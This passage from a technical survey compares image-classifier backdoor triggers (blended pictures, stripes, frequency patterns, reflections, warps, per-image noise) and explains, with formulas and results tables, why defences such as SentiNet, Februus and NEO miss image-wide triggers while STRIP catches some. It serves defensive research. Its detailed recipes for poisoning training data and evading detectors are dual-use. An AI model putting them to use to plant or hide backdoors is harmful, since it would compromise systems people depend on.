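Februus added between 6 and 30 milliseconds per image. Doan and colleagues report 23.3 seconds for SentiNet on the same face-recognition task, while Chou and colleagues report 2.5 seconds for SentiNet, their own system. Februus is much faster than either figure because it needs neither selective search nor a batch of pasted images.

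### Searching without gradients

Both SentiNet and Februus need the network's feature maps and gradients to compute a Grad-CAM heatmap. Someone who has bought a finished model and has its weights can obtain these, but someone who rents access to a model online, and can only send it images and read its answers, cannot. Gao and colleagues list SentiNet as "black-box" in their comparison of detectors, but it is white-box by their own footnote, which defines a white-box method as one that needs access to the model's inner neurons.

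Covering parts of the image also shows which part matters, and it requires only the model's outputs. Selvaraju and colleagues found that heatmaps made this way closely resembled those of Grad-CAM but took far more computation. *Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning* (Udeshi, Peng and colleagues, 2019) uses this method in a detector called NEO.

NEO places a square block at random positions on the image and checks whether the label changes. The block's colour matters, since a yellow block over a yellow trigger might leave the backdoor active. NEO groups the image's pixels into three clusters by colour and gives the block the central colour of the largest cluster, on the assumption that a small trigger will rarely have the image's dominant colour. Udeshi and colleagues calculated that about 100 random placements are enough, on average, to cover almost all of a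 small trigger, and used 400.

A block can also change the predicted label by hiding something important in a clean image, so NEO runs a second check. Suppose the model classifies an image as a 7, but as a 2 when the block covers one corner. NEO pastes the pixels from that corner onto the same place in clean images of 2s. If the model then classifies most of these images as 7s, the corner probably contains a trigger.

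To set the threshold for label changes, the defender pastes random pieces of clean images onto other clean images and measures how often the labels change. The threshold must be well above this rate. This measurement serves a similar purpose to SentiNet's filler because it estimates how much disruption pasting alone causes.

Udeshi and colleagues tested NEO on streams of 500 images, 50 of which had triggers. On US traffic signs, the covering step flagged 40 triggered images and 15 clean ones. The second check, with a threshold of 80%, left 38 triggered images and 8 clean ones flagged, for a detection rate of 76% and an FRR of 1.8%. NEO detected 86% of the triggered images on a face-recognition model and all of them on MNIST.

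These results depend on strong assumptions about the trigger. It must fit inside a square that covers a small fraction of the image, and according to TrojanZoo's documentation, the defender must know its size. Once NEO has confirmed a trigger, it checks only that position on later images. This cuts the time per image to as little as 4.4 milliseconds, but NEO could miss a trigger that appears elsewhere in the next image. Udeshi and colleagues themselves name "distributed triggers" as NEO's particular weakness.

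### When the heatmap misses a small trigger

The search for a region can fail even when the trigger is a small square. *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested SentiNet and STRIP on a backdoor placed in a visual prompt, with the model itself left clean. A visual prompt is a learned pattern of pixels, in this case a border, that a user adds to every image so that an existing model can perform a new task. The trigger was a black-and-white square in the bottom right corner, one sixteenth as wide as the image.

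The experiments used four pretrained models: three conventional image classifiers (RN50, BiT-M and a network trained on Instagram photographs) and CLIP, which matches images with text. They also included a larger, centred square whose pattern was optimised together with the prompt. The table gives the share of triggered images that each detector let through.

| Model | SentiNet, corner square | STRIP, corner square | SentiNet, optimised square | STRIP, optimised square |
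|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 0% | 0.05% | 37.1% | 87.2% |
| BiT-M | 8.3% | 0% | 63.8% | 5.0% |
| Instagram | 1.0% | 0.25% | 74.4% | 7.75% |
| CLIP | 35.2% | 1.35% | 99.7% | 3.3% |

SentiNet also raised more false alarms than STRIP, with an FRR of 6.5% to 12.2% compared with 1.15% to 3.65%. Huang and colleagues examined the corner squares that SentiNet had missed and found that Grad-CAM had failed to locate the trigger accurately in every case. SentiNet had then pasted the wrong pixels onto the clean images, and no later step could correct the mistake.

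The CLIP model in this test is a transformer that divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, which gives a grid of only 7 × 7 cells. That may be one reason Grad-CAM did worst on this model, though Huang and colleagues did not test this.

The RN50 results for the optimised square need caution because the trigger fooled that model only about 62% of the time, so many of the images that the detectors let through may have been harmless. The weak trigger also explains STRIP's poor result there, since the entropy test depends on confident predictions. Neither problem applies to CLIP, which the optimised square fooled on 99.94% of images. SentiNet let through almost all of them, while STRIP caught nearly 97%.

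## Triggers that spread over the whole image

The squares that SentiNet missed on CLIP were local triggers, so a better heatmap might have revealed them. Researchers have also built non-local triggers from cartoon pictures, stripes, reflections, colour changes, slight distortions of shape and photo filters. They often group these as "global" or "invisible" triggers, although the triggers work in quite different ways.

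### Four properties of a trigger

Triggers differ in how much of the image they change and in how they change it. An additive trigger overlays the same pattern on every input, while a transformation trigger alters what is already in the image, for example by bending or recolouring it. Triggers also differ in whether every image receives the same change or each receives its own. Some models respond only to a near copy of the trigger used in training, while others respond to a wide range of similar changes.

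Spreading a trigger over the whole image can be enough to defeat a method that searches for a localized region, but detection by STRIP depends on whether the trigger still works after the input is blended with other images.

A trigger called "blended" or "global" does not necessarily cover the whole image. "Blended" describes how an attacker adds a pattern, whatever its size. In the experiments of *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, the "blended" trigger was a faint square of 20 × 20 pixels in the corner of a 224 × 224 image, less than 1% of the picture. Reese and colleagues use "global" both for effects that cover the entire image and for triggers that work on images of any class, which can include a small sticker.

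### Patterns added to the image

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a full-frame picture into each image. If x is the image, k the picture and α the blend ratio, the result is

x′ = αk + (1 − α)x

With α = 0.2, a white trigger pixel (255) changes a grey image pixel (100) to 0.2 × 255 + 0.8 × 100 = 131. No pixel can change by more than a fifth of the full brightness range.

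Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon and a pattern of random noise to attack a face-recognition model that covered 1,283 people. The attack worked best when the pattern was stronger than in the training images. In one test, they blended the noise into the poisoned training images at a ratio of 0.1. The attack success rate was 28% when they used the same ratio on new images, 86% at a ratio of 0.2 and nearly 100% at 0.5. They counted only predictions with a probability above 85%. The model also gave the target label for the pattern alone, without a face. A different pattern never worked, even when they dropped the 85% requirement.

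*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) found a similar tolerance for changes in colour. Under the strongest random colour distortion in one test, the model's accuracy on clean images fell to 46%, but a blended trigger still worked 99.5% of the time.

The trigger known as SIG is a pattern of stripes. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, add a signal v to the image, so that x′ = x + v. For traffic signs, the signal in row i and column j is

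v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf/m)

where m is the number of columns, f the number of waves across the image and Δ their height. With Δ = 20 and f = 6, the image gets six faint vertical stripes that brighten or darken it by at most 20 levels out of 255. In a picture 32 pixels wide, only the four columns where the wave crosses zero stay the same. The formula contains nothing about the image, so every image gets identical stripes.

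Stripes would stand out against the plain background of a handwritten digit, so for MNIST Barni and colleagues used a ramp, v(i, j) = jΔ/m, which gradually brightens the image from left to right. They altered only training images from the target class and left the labels correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. The network can classify these images without the ramp, which makes it harder for it to learn the backdoor. When they added the ramp to 30% of the training images of the digit 7, the same ramp made the network classify only 49% of other digits as 7s. A ramp more than twice as strong worked on 87%.

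In another test, Barni and colleagues trained one network to classify images with a ramp signal as "5" and images with a triangle signal, which brightens towards the middle and then darkens, as "9". Both signals worked, but the network sometimes confused the two digits when an image contained the ramp. The researchers suggest that the signals may have been too similar.

An attacker can also define a pattern by its frequencies. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression uses, expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a coefficient for its strength. Low-frequency waves represent broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves represent edges and fine texture. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies, as *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) points out.

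Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, divide the image into blocks of 32 × 32 pixels and change one middle-frequency and one high-frequency coefficient in each block. They alter only the two channels that carry colour, since people are less sensitive to colour than to brightness. Each change affects every pixel in its block, but only slightly. With the standard scaling of the DCT, their default change of 50 moves no pixel by more than 50 × 2/32, or about 3 levels out of 255. Their attack, FTrojan, had an average success rate of 98.78%.

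FTrojan may look like a transformation trigger, but it is additive because the DCT is linear. If D is the transform and c the change in the coefficients, then

D⁻¹(D(x) + c) = x + D⁻¹(c)

The last term doesn't depend on the image, so an attacker can compute the pattern once and lay it over any picture, as Wang and colleagues note. Another attack, FIBA, instead mixes the low-frequency components of two images, according to *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023).

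### Simulated reflections

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, imitate the reflections that appear when someone takes a photograph through a window. Their attack, Refool, uses the formula

x′ = x + r ⊗ k

where r is the reflected picture and k a small grid of weights called a kernel. The symbol ⊗ stands for convolution, which spreads each pixel of r over its surroundings according to the kernel. If the reflection is as sharp as the scene behind the glass, k is just a number between 0.05 and 0.4 that dims it. If it is out of focus, k is a blur. Thick glass reflects light more than once, so in that case k produces two copies of the picture a few pixels apart.

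Like SIG, the reflection attack adds a pattern, but the pattern varies from image to image. Liu and colleagues started with 5,000 ordinary photographs, kept the 200 that worked best, and added one of these at random to each image. Unlike a sample-specific trigger, the reflection does not depend on what the image contains.

In tests on traffic signs, faces and everyday objects, Refool succeeded on 75% to 92% of images. Like Barni and colleagues, Liu and colleagues left the training labels correct. The network had clearly learned something that many reflections share. But the reflections in the tests came from the same 200 photographs as those in training, so the results do not show that any real-world reflection would set off the backdoor.

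Variation also makes a trigger harder to remove, even for someone who knows what it is. When Liu and colleagues subtracted the stripes from traffic signs attacked with SIG, the attack's success rate fell from 73% to 17%. An algorithm for removing reflections only reduced Refool's success rate from 92% to 85%.

### Changes of colour

*Color Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shifts the colour of every pixel by the same amount. The trigger t is three numbers added to the three colour values of each pixel p, so p′ = p + t. In the usual red, green and blue values, a shift of (10, 0, −5) would give the whole picture a slight reddish tint.

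Although the colour shift is added to the image, it is closer to a transformation trigger than to SIG, because it has no shapes or edges of its own and only recolours what is there. Jiang and colleagues also report their main results in LUV, a colour space that separates lightness from colour. The conversion between LUV and RGB is not linear, so a constant shift in LUV changes red, green and blue by different amounts in different pixels.

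*UNICORN* (2023) includes two related triggers in its experiments. One applies an Instagram filter, such as "Kelvin" or "Moon". The other reduces the number of colour levels (quantisation) and uses dithering to spread the rounding errors over nearby pixels. If a channel has eight evenly spaced levels, values of 100 and 120 both become 109 before dithering. The same rounding rule applies to every pixel, but it brightens a pixel at 100 and darkens one at 120, so no fixed pattern could reproduce its effect on every image.

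### Bending the image

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) moves the content of the image by tiny distances without changing the colours. Nguyen and Tran reasoned that people easily notice something foreign in a picture but are bad at recognising small distortions of shape.

A warping field M gives every pixel a horizontal and a vertical shift. Each pixel in the new image takes its value from the point in the original that its shift leads to. That point usually lies between pixels, so its value is a weighted average of the nearest ones. Suppose a pixel with a value of 100 has a neighbour on its right with a value of 200. A shift of a quarter of a pixel to the right gives 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 200 = 125. In a patch of clear sky, where neighbouring pixels are equal, the same shift changes nothing. The warp therefore covers the whole image but mainly changes pixel values at edges and in textured areas.

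Nguyen and Tran create the field in four steps:

1. They place a grid of k × k control points evenly over the image and draw a random horizontal and vertical shift for each.
2. They divide all these shifts by their average size and multiply them by a strength setting s, so that the average size becomes s.
3. They interpolate smoothly between the control points to obtain a shift for every pixel.
4. They limit any shift that would read from outside the image.

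In symbols, M = φ(↑(ψ(R) × s)), where R contains the random shifts, ψ divides them by their average size, ↑ interpolates and φ applies the limit. For example, random shifts of 0.1, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.2 have an average size of 0.2, so with s = 0.5 they become 0.25, −0.75, 0.5 and −0.5.

The main experiments used s = 0.5 and a 4 × 4 grid, so 16 control points determine the shifts of all 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 photograph. Neighbouring pixels move almost together, which keeps the picture smooth. Nguyen and Tran found the effect almost invisible when k was below 6 and s below 0.75. The attack worked less well when either setting was very small, because the warped images looked so much like clean ones that the network treated their false labels as mistakes in the data.

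The attacker draws the warping field M once and uses it for every image. Even so, a network trained only on clean images and images warped with M learned to recognise small pixel-level artefacts of the warping rather than the warp itself. When Nguyen and Tran searched for the smallest pattern that would make such a network classify an image as "airplane", they found only scattered dots.

They therefore added training images with other warps and kept these images' true labels. Each of these warps is M plus a separate random shift at every pixel. The random shifts are about as large as those in M, but they change abruptly from one pixel to the next. To classify all the training images correctly, the network must now distinguish the smooth warp from rough versions of it and can't rely only on general traces of warping.

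The table shows how the finished networks performed. The last column gives their accuracy when the image had one of the other warps.

| Images | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success | Accuracy with other warps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.52% | 99.86% | 98.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.15% | 99.55% | 93.55% |
| GTSRB | 98.97% | 98.78% | 98.01% |
| CelebA (faces) | 78.99% | 99.33% | 76.74% |

The choice of warp made little difference. With eight different random fields on CIFAR-10, the average success rate was 99.40%.

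The last column shows a low tolerance for roughness in the warp. It is unclear whether a completely different smooth warp would also set off the backdoor, because the other warps in training were all variations on M. But the match does not have to be exact to the pixel. Nguyen and Tran showed 50 clean and 50 triggered images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, and the attack still succeeded on 96% of the triggered ones.

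They also tested whether people could spot the trigger. For each of five attacks, they taught 40 people how the attack worked, then showed them 25 traffic signs mixed with 25 triggered copies and asked which images were genuine. With WaNet, 28.0% of the 2,000 answers were wrong, compared with 7.7% for Refool, 7.4% for a patch, 5.7% for a blended picture and 2.6% for SIG.

WaNet was therefore much harder to see than the earlier triggers, at least at the strengths Nguyen and Tran chose for them. People still did better than guessing, which would have given 50% wrong answers. The images people identified most often included a round sign that was no longer quite round and a sign with a slightly curved edge.

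### Changes computed for each image

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* hides a short string of text in the image. The attacker trains two networks together. An encoder takes an image and a string, such as the name of the target class, and returns a nearly identical image. A decoder tries to recover the string from the returned image. The training loss penalizes differences between the original and returned images, and errors in the recovered string.

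The encoder's changes look like faint noise over the whole image. They depend on the image, so the same string produces a different pattern in a photograph of a dog than in one of a car. The classifier learns from poisoned examples to link traces of the hidden string to the target class, without using the decoder.

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* calls an attack sample-specific if no two images carry the same trigger. Whether an attack qualifies depends on what counts as the trigger. Chen and colleagues' attack blends a picture k into each image x, changing each pixel by α(k − x). This change differs from image to image, but the paper treats k as the trigger and therefore classes the attack as fixed. WaNet applies a single warp to every image, which also changes the pixels differently in each one. With the encoder, the attacker has no picture or warp to copy from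 one image to the next. But the definition requires only that the patterns differ, not that one image's pattern would fail on another, so it does not establish how much variation in the trigger the model tolerates.

*FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) also uses triggers that adapt to the image. Some are filters from FaceApp, a commercial photo app that can make a person look older or younger, or add make-up or a smile. FaceApp's method is not public, so we can't give a formula for these filters. Sarkar and colleagues measured how much of the picture each filter changed. The success rates below come from the more heavily poisoned of their two training sets.

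| Filter | Share of the image changed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Old age | 88.37% | 85% |
| Young age | 78.72% | 94.73% |
| Make-up | 79.92% | 68.42% |
| Smile | 77.73% | 89.47% |

The other triggers in the study are real facial expressions. The attack succeeded 90% of the time with a natural smile, 80% with a slightly open mouth, 70% with raised eyebrows and 60% with narrowed eyes. These figures are rough because Sarkar and colleagues had only ten triggered test images for each expression. People smile in different ways, so the backdoor must have worked despite considerable variation in the trigger.

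Sarkar and colleagues describe their triggers in general as spread over the entire image. This fits the filters, but they also write that the natural expressions affect only a portion of the face. A raised eyebrow, for example, is a transformation trigger that varies from person to person but covers only a small area.

### How the triggers compare

| Trigger | Extent | Kind of change | Variation between images | Tolerance |
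|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended picture (Chen and colleagues) | Whole image | Adds a picture | None | High for strength, low for a different picture |
| Stripes (SIG) | Nearly whole image | Adds a pattern | None | Stronger signals work better |
| Frequency change (FTrojan) | Whole image | Adds a pattern | None | Filtering out fine detail can weaken it |
| Reflection (Refool) | Much of the image | Adds a picture | Random choice from 200 pictures | High within that set |
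| Colour shift (Jiang and colleagues) | Whole image | Recolours | Same shift | Survives common image processing |
| Warp (WaNet) | Whole image, except flat areas | Moves existing content | Same warp, different pixel changes | Low for rough warps, but survives rephotographing |
| Hidden string (sample-specific) | Whole image | Adds noise | Computed for each image | Not established |
| Photo filter (FaceHack) | 78–88% of the image | Alters the face | Adapts to each face | High |
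| Facial expression (FaceHack) | Part of the face | Alters the face | Differs from person to person | High |

Current classifications rarely separate these columns. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) sorts triggers into local, global and multiple, and puts Refool in the last group, although a reflection can also cover most of an image. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) lists patches, blended patterns and dynamic triggers, which mixes extent, kind of change and variation. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat dependence on the input separately, but their list of trigger types still mixes patches, defined by their extent, with warps, defined by the kind of change.

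Most of the triggers in these recent works date from 2017 to 2021. A newer property is a condition on when the trigger works. Reese and colleagues describe triggers that work only for a single source class, triggers that work only at a particular place in the image, and triggers with a spectral condition. Spectral triggers can be as small as a coloured polygon or cover the whole picture. Such a condition is independent of all four properties in the table. FaceHack's filters also had such a condition, since each worked only on pictures of one chosen person.

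Other recent work suggests that changes other than the original trigger can activate a backdoor. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) studied models attacked with patches, blended pictures, WaNet and patterns computed for each image. For each backdoor, they measured how the original trigger shifted the model's internal features, then searched for small pixel changes that caused a similar shift. These alternative triggers succeeded more than 90% of the time, even after defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance.

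Small, carefully chosen pixel changes can also fool a model that has no backdoor, so Abad and colleagues checked that their changes moved the features in the same direction as the original trigger. If they are right, a WaNet model that correctly classifies images with rough warps may still respond to a change that is not a warp.

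## Why saliency maps miss image-wide triggers

A sticker that controls the prediction usually appears as a sharp peak on a saliency map, such as Grad-CAM's heatmap. A warp or a pattern of stripes contributes a little almost everywhere, so the map may have no unusual peak. SentiNet and Februus still select the strongest region of the map, but that region does not separate the trigger from the rest of the image.

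### An example with 16 cells

Suppose a network's heatmap is a 4 × 4 grid, so each cell covers one sixteenth of the image. A photograph with a dog in the four central cells also carries a trigger, and the network classifies the photograph as "airplane". SentiNet computes the heatmap for "airplane" and keeps every cell above 15% of the maximum. The table gives three invented heatmaps with the same maximum.

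| Trigger | Central cells | Other cells | Cutoff | Cells in the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker in one corner | 1 | 10 in the corner, 0 elsewhere | 1.5 | 1 of 16 |
| Image-wide, fairly even effect | 10 | 5 | 1.5 | 16 of 16 |
| Image-wide, much stronger effect on the dog | 10 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 of 16 |

Only the first mask isolates the trigger. The second covers the whole image, and the third covers the dog, much as the mask for a clean photograph would.

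A short calculation shows when each of the last two masks appears. Let t be the amount that the trigger adds to every cell, and b the extra amount in the cells with the dog. The extra may come from the dog itself, if it shares some features with the target class, or from the trigger, since a warp changes edges and fur more than clear sky. The peak is t + b, so the background stays in the mask only if

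t > 0.15 (t + b)

which means that b must be less than about 5.7 times t. Above that, the mask shrinks to the dog.

The background can drop out of the mask even when it contributes more in total than the dog does. For example, suppose a dog covers 20 of the 196 cells in VGG-16's 14 × 14 grid. If t = 1 and b = 6, the peak is 7 and the cutoff is 1.05, so the mask contains only the dog's 20 cells. The values in those cells add up to 140 and the values in the other 176 cells add up to 176, so more than half of the evidence for "airplane" lies outside the region that SentiNet cuts out.

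Subtracting the areas of other classes may not repair the mask. Chou and colleagues expected some segments of the image to reveal its true class, because a small attack would be missing from them. An image-wide trigger is present in every segment, and the model classifies any segment that contains enough of it as "airplane" too. SentiNet discards predictions of the original class, so it may be left with only a few unreliable predictions. If it recognises the dog, subtracting the dog's area turns the second mask into a frame of 12 cells and leaves the third mask empty.

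### Pasting the region onto clean images

When SentiNet pastes the corner sticker onto 100 clean images, the model labels most of them "airplane". Pasting noise of the same size instead barely lowers the model's confidence, so SentiNet raises an alarm.

With the second mask, pasting replaces each clean image completely. SentiNet now has 100 copies of the suspect image, and the model gives them all the same label. The suspect image therefore gets the highest possible hijacking score, 100 out of 100, but so would any clean image with a mask of that size. The filler control doesn't separate the two either, because the noise covers every pixel in both cases and the model's average confidence is the same. The clean image and the attack end up at the same point on SentiNet's graph, so no boundary could separate them.

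Treating very large masks as suspicious would cause false alarms on clean close-ups whose subject fills the frame, and it would not help with the third mask.

The third mask cuts out the dog with only a quarter of the trigger. If the backdoor needs more than that, the model will classify few of the clean images as "airplane", and the region will look like a small ordinary object. If a quarter is enough, SentiNet could still catch the attack. That seems more likely with repeating stripes than with WaNet's warp, which shifts different parts of the image in different directions.

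A trigger computed for one image may fail on another, even if the defender copies all of it. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* tested this by adding the noise computed for one image to a different one. The attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 23.3% on ImageNet, but only from 100% to 98.1% on a set of celebrity faces, perhaps because faces resemble each other. The noise for faces was therefore nearly as reusable as a fixed trigger, so if SentiNet misses it, the likely reason is that it covers the whole image.

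Februus erases the masked region and fills it in, so the same masks are a problem for it too. With the third mask, it would remove the dog and leave the trigger in the other 12 cells. With the second, it would have nothing left to rebuild the image from. *HaS-Nets* (2020) makes the same argument about invisible triggers in general, stating that they make the heatmap highlight much of the image. In practice, Februus limits how much it removes to protect accuracy on clean images, so some of the trigger would remain.

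NEO doesn't use a heatmap, but it has a similar problem. It covers one small square of the image at a time, and the uncovered part of an image-wide trigger may be enough to keep the label from changing.

### Large and transparent objects

Chou and colleagues found a milder version of the problem when they enlarged their adversarial patches and made them more transparent. Patches larger than about 35% of the image could fall below SentiNet's decision boundary and still fool the model 90% of the time.

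Chou and colleagues point out that a large enough picture of a real toaster would also make the network classify the image as "toaster", which raises the question of what counts as an attack.

This experiment used a network without a backdoor, so the limit of 0.35 may not apply exactly to backdoor triggers. But the full-frame cartoon of Chen and colleagues goes much further in both size and transparency. It covers the entire image and, at a blend ratio of 0.2, is 80% transparent.

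Chou and colleagues leave such attacks for further study. For attacks with several separate patches, they suggest more detailed heatmaps, such as those from Grad-CAM++, a successor to Grad-CAM. More detail could help outline each patch, but a trigger that covers the whole image has no separate region to outline.

The SentiNet paper also argues that its method works better against stronger attacks, because a stronger trigger causes more clean images to be misclassified when it is pasted onto them. This holds only if the region SentiNet cuts out contains enough of the trigger to work. WaNet's warp succeeds on about 99% of images, but that would not help SentiNet if the region contained too little of the warp.

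Size alone is less of a problem for Februus, which, according to Guo and colleagues, can handle triggers that cover up to 25% of a CIFAR-10 image or 50% of a face. A solid object of that size still has an edge, and Februus can use the clean pixels beyond it for the repair. Doan and colleagues add that a trigger covering more than a quarter of the image would be hard to use in the physical world. That is reasonable for stickers and signs, but an attacker who can edit the image file can change every pixel.

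### Heatmaps published by the attacks' designers

Much of the evidence that image-wide triggers defeat saliency detectors is example heatmaps from the papers that introduced the triggers. These heatmaps can show that Grad-CAM does not locate the trigger in the chosen images, but they do not give a detection rate, because the later steps of SentiNet or Februus could still change the outcome.

Nguyen and Tran compare heatmaps from WaNet models with those from clean models. On warped images, the map for the attacker's class looks like an ordinary map for the correct class. They call the attack "undetectable by this algorithm" because the warp affects the entire image. They ran STRIP and two other defences on their models, but report no results for SentiNet, Februus or NEO.

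*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* presents its heatmaps as a test of SentiNet. Grad-CAM located two comparison triggers, a solid square and a faint one, but not the sample-specific noise. The paper attributes the difference to the noise changing from image to image. But the squares were also small, while the noise covered the whole picture, so the comparison can't show which property mattered. The paper also says that the first step of a saliency defence depends on whether the trigger is "compact and big enough".

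The paper's appendix includes a possible counterexample, a trigger adapted from an attack on video recognition. The paper describes it as a universal adversarial perturbation, meaning one optimised pattern that works on many images, and reports that Grad-CAM "stably identified" it. Such perturbations often cover the whole image. If this one did, spreading a trigger across the image does not guarantee an ordinary-looking heatmap. But the attack on video used a small patch, so the adapted trigger may also have been local.

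The more recent *3S-Attack* (Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2025) uses Grad-CAM itself to design the trigger. It applies Grad-CAM to a separate clean model to find features that the model associates with the target class, then adds faint traces of these features to other images. The attack succeeded on 94.12% of German traffic signs and 97.42% of photographs in Animal-10, a set with ten kinds of animals.

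Yin and colleagues' example heatmaps for the backdoored model highlight a visible patch when there is one. With the 3S trigger, they highlight the sign or the animal, as they do for clean images. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the trigger using features that already belong to a normal class. They conclude that the attack also bypasses defences derived from Grad-CAM, but they did not test it against SentiNet or Februus. Comparing the network's internal activations still exposed the target class on both sets of images.

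Yin and colleagues' paper and the one on sample-specific triggers both describe SentiNet inaccurately. The first says SentiNet covers the important area and checks whether the prediction changes, which is closer to NEO. The second says it compares the heatmaps of different images. Both leave out the pasting step, which determines whether SentiNet raises an alarm.

*An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature* (2024) uses Grad-CAM heatmaps to argue that its trigger resists Februus. The heatmaps highlight the main content of both clean and triggered images, so Februus would probably remove the wrong region, but a direct test would measure how often the attack still succeeds after Februus repairs the image.

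In these examples, the heatmap may accurately show which parts of the image the network relied on. But *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) describes how an attacker can also train a model to produce misleading heatmaps, which can hide even a local trigger.

### Measured results for SentiNet and Februus

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), which proposes a rival detector, tests a new implementation of SentiNet on 4,000 images each from a German traffic sign dataset and CIFAR-10, half of them with triggers. Against ordinary fixed triggers, SentiNet caught 91.5% of attacks on the traffic signs and 90.3% on CIFAR-10. The published precision figures imply that it also flagged about 3.6% and 2.9% of the clean images, respectively.

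SentiNet's detection rate against a "dynamic" trigger was 0% on both datasets. This trigger is a pattern computed for each image and scattered over several parts of it. A pattern made for one image generally does not activate the backdoor in another. The model still correctly classified 96.1% of traffic signs and 88.6% of CIFAR-10 images when they carried a pattern made for a different image.

The trigger therefore violates both of SentiNet's assumptions, that triggers are localized and that they are universal. Either violation could explain the zero. *Demon in the Variant* (2019) shows that a trigger can escape SentiNet just by not being universal. It tested a trigger that works only on images from chosen source classes, and SentiNet failed because the region it cut out did not control the prediction on most other images.

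A test of Februus separates the two assumptions better, because Februus does not need the trigger to be universal. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (2022) tested it against five attacks. One used small patches, with 20 different patterns and positions. Two blended a faint full-frame pattern into the image at a ratio of 0.1, either random noise or one of five pictures. The other two were WaNet and the scattered trigger from the SentiNet test. Without a defence, every attack succeeded on more than 98% of images. The table gives the attack success rate after Februus repaired the images.

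| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Faces | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patches | 12.63% | 21.02% | 42.96% | 96.24% |
| Full-frame noise | 43.59% | 75.75% | 93.27% | 100% |
| Full-frame pictures | 92.67% | 97.83% | 98.59% | 100% |
| Scattered, computed for each image | 49.52% | 70.02% | 99.98% | 92.40% |
| WaNet | 98.70% | 70.10% | 97.30% | 80.46% |

On the first three datasets, every non-local trigger survived Februus more often than the patches did. The full-frame pictures are the clearest case. An attacker can add the same picture to any image, so Februus's failure cannot be due to the trigger changing with the image's content. The paper's explanation is that Grad-CAM suits only triggers that look like patches.

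The MNIST results provide little evidence about the effect of spread, because Februus failed against the patches there too. How far a trigger spreads does not fully determine how well it survives the repair. On CIFAR-10, the full-frame noise and the pictures gave very different results, although both covered the whole image at the same blend ratio.

Februus performed much worse in this test than in the original one, where almost no attacks survived the repair. It also lowered the backdoored CIFAR-10 models' accuracy on clean images by 27 to 56 percentage points, far above the 2% limit Doan and colleagues had set. According to the paper, this happens because Februus removes areas that contain no trigger but are important for recognising the object.

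A coarse heatmap may have contributed. The CIFAR-10 network in this test, PreActResNet-18, normally ends in a 4 × 4 grid for images of this size. If the heatmap came from that layer, each cell covered 64 pixels, while a patch had only 25. A better-tuned Februus might remove patches with less damage, which could change the exact rates in the table.

However, removing more of the image might not stop WaNet. On CIFAR-10, Februus's repair lowered the WaNet model's accuracy on clean images from about 94% to 39%, but lowered the attack success rate only from 99.59% to 98.70%. We would expect this if Februus had erased much of the object but left enough of the warp elsewhere in the image to trigger the backdoor.

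## Why blending exposes some image-wide triggers and destroys others

A trigger that fills the whole image gives SentiNet and Februus no region to isolate. STRIP doesn't need one, and Gao and colleagues showed that it can catch such a trigger. They laid a Hello Kitty picture over entire CIFAR-10 photographs at 70% transparency, so each pixel was 30% cartoon and 70% photograph. The attack success rate was 99.98%. After STRIP's blending, the highest entropy of any triggered input was 0.0024 bits and the lowest of any clean input was 0.0035, so a threshold between the two would have made no errors.

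The gap is tiny, but a defender wouldn't have to place the threshold inside it. On the other CIFAR-10 models in the paper, thresholds set from clean scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.46 bits, at least 40 times the highest score of any image with the cartoon. A threshold in that range would have caught every attack and raised a few false alarms.

Gao and colleagues also tested how faint a trigger can be. They used the small trigger b instead of the cartoon, trained a separate model for each level of transparency, and set the FRR to 0.5%.

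| Transparency | Attack success | Highest triggered entropy | Threshold | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0.000004 | 0.100 | 0% |
| 60% | 100% | Almost 0 | 0.146 | 0% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.017 | 0.155 | 0% |
| 80% | 100% | 0.017 | 0.153 | 0% |
| 90% | 99.93% | 0.622 | 0.225 | 0.10% |

At 90% transparency, a white trigger pixel on a black background has a brightness of about 26 out of 255. If STRIP then mixes the image equally with a black one, the pixel's brightness falls to about 13. Even so, STRIP missed only about one triggered input in 1,000.

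A trigger therefore doesn't escape the entropy test just by covering the whole image or by being faint. NEO assumes the trigger is a patch, but STRIP had already detected a trigger picture as large as the photograph itself, so Nguyen and Tran's claim that all earlier defences make this assumption is too broad. WaNet's warp does escape STRIP in their tests, so something other than its size must explain why.

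### What blending does to a trigger

Suppose STRIP mixes the input with a clean image z, giving the input a weight of a and the clean image a weight of b. An input with an additive trigger is x + d, where d is the fixed pattern. If no pixel exceeds the maximum brightness, the blended copy is

a(x + d) + bz = (ax + bz) + ad

The part in brackets is the copy STRIP would have made without the trigger. The last term is the pattern scaled by a. It doesn't depend on z, so with a = 0.5 every copy contains the same pattern at half strength.

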